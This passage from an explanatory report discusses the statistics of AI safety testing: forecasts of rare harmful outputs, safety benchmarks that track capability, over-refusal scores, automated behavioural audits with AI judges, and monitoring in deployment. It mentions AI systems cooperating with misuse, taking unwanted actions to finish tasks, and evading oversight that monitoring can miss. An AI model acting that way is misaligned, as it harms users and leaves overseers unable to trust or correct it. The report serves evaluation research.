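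The average error was 1.7 powers of ten, or a factor of about 50. If this average covers the same forecasts as the 72%, the remaining forecasts must have been wrong by a factor of more than 3,000 on average. The method was usually close but sometimes failed badly, and it gave no uncertainty estimate that would help a developer tell which forecasts were far off.

Jones and colleagues also ran a more realistic test. They sampled at least 100 responses to each of 10,000 prompts and checked them for useful instructions. The average error was only a factor of about 1.5. But a tester can't measure probabilities far below 1% this way, because a prompt that produces useful instructions once in 10,000 attempts will usually produce none in 100 responses. The test therefore suits behaviour that the worst prompts already produce fairly often.

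All these forecasts assume that future prompts come from the same source as the test prompts. People who want harmful answers will change their prompts when the first ones fail, and Jones and colleagues did not test the effect of such changes. The method would also be hard to apply to AISI's agents, because it would need many runs of each long task.

Another approach is to search for the rare failures directly. *PosteriorBench* (2026) tests algorithms meant to generate transcripts of a rare behaviour that match those the AI system itself would produce. None of the earlier training methods it tested beat a simple baseline, which samples transcripts from the system until it has enough genuine examples and then trains a copy of the system on them. If the behaviour occurs once in 10,000 transcripts, collecting 100 examples takes about a million transcripts. Developers can use the copy to see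 what the failures look like, but they still need the original system to measure how often the failures happen.

### Do safety scores measure something other than capability?

A safety test that records plenty of failures can still measure general capability instead of safety. *Safetywashing* (2024) compared safety benchmarks with general capability across dozens of AI systems and found that many safety scores rose with both capability and training compute. A developer could therefore present an ordinary gain in capability as progress on safety.

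*What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (2026) examined 56 benchmarks and found that those with the same capability label tended to rank AI systems similarly, while those with the same safety label did not. Two benchmarks that each had a correlation of 0.9 with general capability would have a correlation of at least 0.62 with each other. Weak agreement between safety benchmarks therefore means that they can't all be close copies of a capability score. According to the paper, this doesn't make them bad tests, because a label such as "safety" may cover several properties.

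*Item Response Theory for AI Safety* (2026) estimated the number of these properties by factor analysis of 134 AI systems' results on eight safety benchmarks. One factor explained 47% of the variance and fitted poorly, while three explained 77% and fitted well. The main factor is strictness in refusing requests. HarmBench and SORRY-Bench, which reward refusals of harmful requests, are at one end, and OR-Bench-Hard, which penalises refusals of harmless requests that look harmful, is at the other. An AI system that refused every request would score very well on the first two and very badly on the third.

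The evidence for exactly three factors is less firm. One form of parallel analysis kept three and another kept two. Two benchmarks define the second factor, and another two define the third. Two benchmarks alone aren't enough to determine each one's loading, and the refusal benchmarks add little information about the second factor because it is almost unrelated to refusal strictness. Adding one or two benchmarks for each of the smaller factors would help more than adding a hundred AI systems.

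Support for a common safety factor is even weaker for agents. *Safety, or Just Capability?* (2026) analysed agent-safety scores together with two measures of capability. The first component explained 48.7% of the variance, but it combined capability with some of the safety scores and put safety on AgentHarm, a test of harmful agent tasks, at the opposite end. With ranks instead of raw scores, the share fell to 40.8% and parallel analysis kept no factors. The study does not infer a latent safety factor. It also found that an apparent trade-off between two of the benchmarks in a small group of AI systems disappeared in a larger group.

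Changing one property of a system gives more direct evidence than correlations between existing systems. *When No Benchmark Exists* (2026) compared ordinary AI systems with "abliterated" versions, which have had their tendency to refuse removed, and also compared systems of different sizes. An AI judge scored the transcripts for many kinds of behaviour. Three scores, including cooperation with human misuse, changed clearly when refusal was removed but only slightly with size. The score for bizarre behaviour rose with size but barely changed when refusal was removed. Removing refusal is only one safety change, so a score that barely responds to it might still respond to another, such as training against deception.

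### Thirty behaviours in one audit

Developers of leading AI systems publish system cards, documents that report how they tested a new system. *Automated Behavioral Audit*, a summary of the method in the 2026 card for Claude Mythos Preview, describes 2,300 sessions based on about 1,150 handwritten scenarios. In each session, one AI system plays the user, simulates tool results, and can rewind the conversation to try something else. Another then scores the transcript on roughly 30 behaviours. A contents list from Anthropic groups the results under six headings, from cooperation with misuse to character traits.

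If a behaviour never appeared in 2,300 independent sessions, the upper bound on its rate would be 0.13%. But each scenario has two sessions, and with a correlation of 0.5 between them, the 2,300 sessions are equivalent to about 1,530 independent ones. This raises the bound to 0.20%, or to 0.42% if all 30 bounds have to hold together. If only one scenario in 20 gives the system an opportunity for the behaviour, the upper bound on how often it takes that opportunity is about 4%.

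These bounds apply to scenarios like those Anthropic's staff wrote. The scenarios are meant to be difficult, so rates may be much lower in ordinary use, but they could be higher in situations nobody thought of. Comparisons between systems are also uncertain. If one system shows a behaviour in 20 sessions and its successor shows it in 10, the difference of 10 has a 95% margin of error of about 11. Among 30 behaviours, one or two will probably seem to have changed by chance.

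The AI judge adds its own errors. Suppose a behaviour occurs in 0.1% of 3,000 transcripts and the judge wrongly flags 1% of the clean ones. It will flag about 30 clean transcripts and at most three genuine cases. If it also misses a fifth of genuine cases, the upper bound on the behaviour's rate after a test with no flags rises from 3/n to 3.75/n. *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (2026) warns against calculating statistics directly from a judge's scores and provides corrections. For rare behaviour, people can check every flagged transcript, but they also need to read a sample of the unflagged ones to estimate how many genuine cases the judge misses.

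Monitoring actual use provides far more trials than an audit. In the system card for Claude Opus 5, Anthropic reports that certain unwanted actions, taken to complete the user's task, occurred in fewer than 0.01% of the responses it monitored. To support a bound that low for future use, a developer would need at least 30,000 independent responses with no such actions, and more if there were any. Anthropic also reports finding no cases of the model evading oversight. The rule of three is least reliable for that behaviour, because monitoring will miss the cases in which evasion succeeds.
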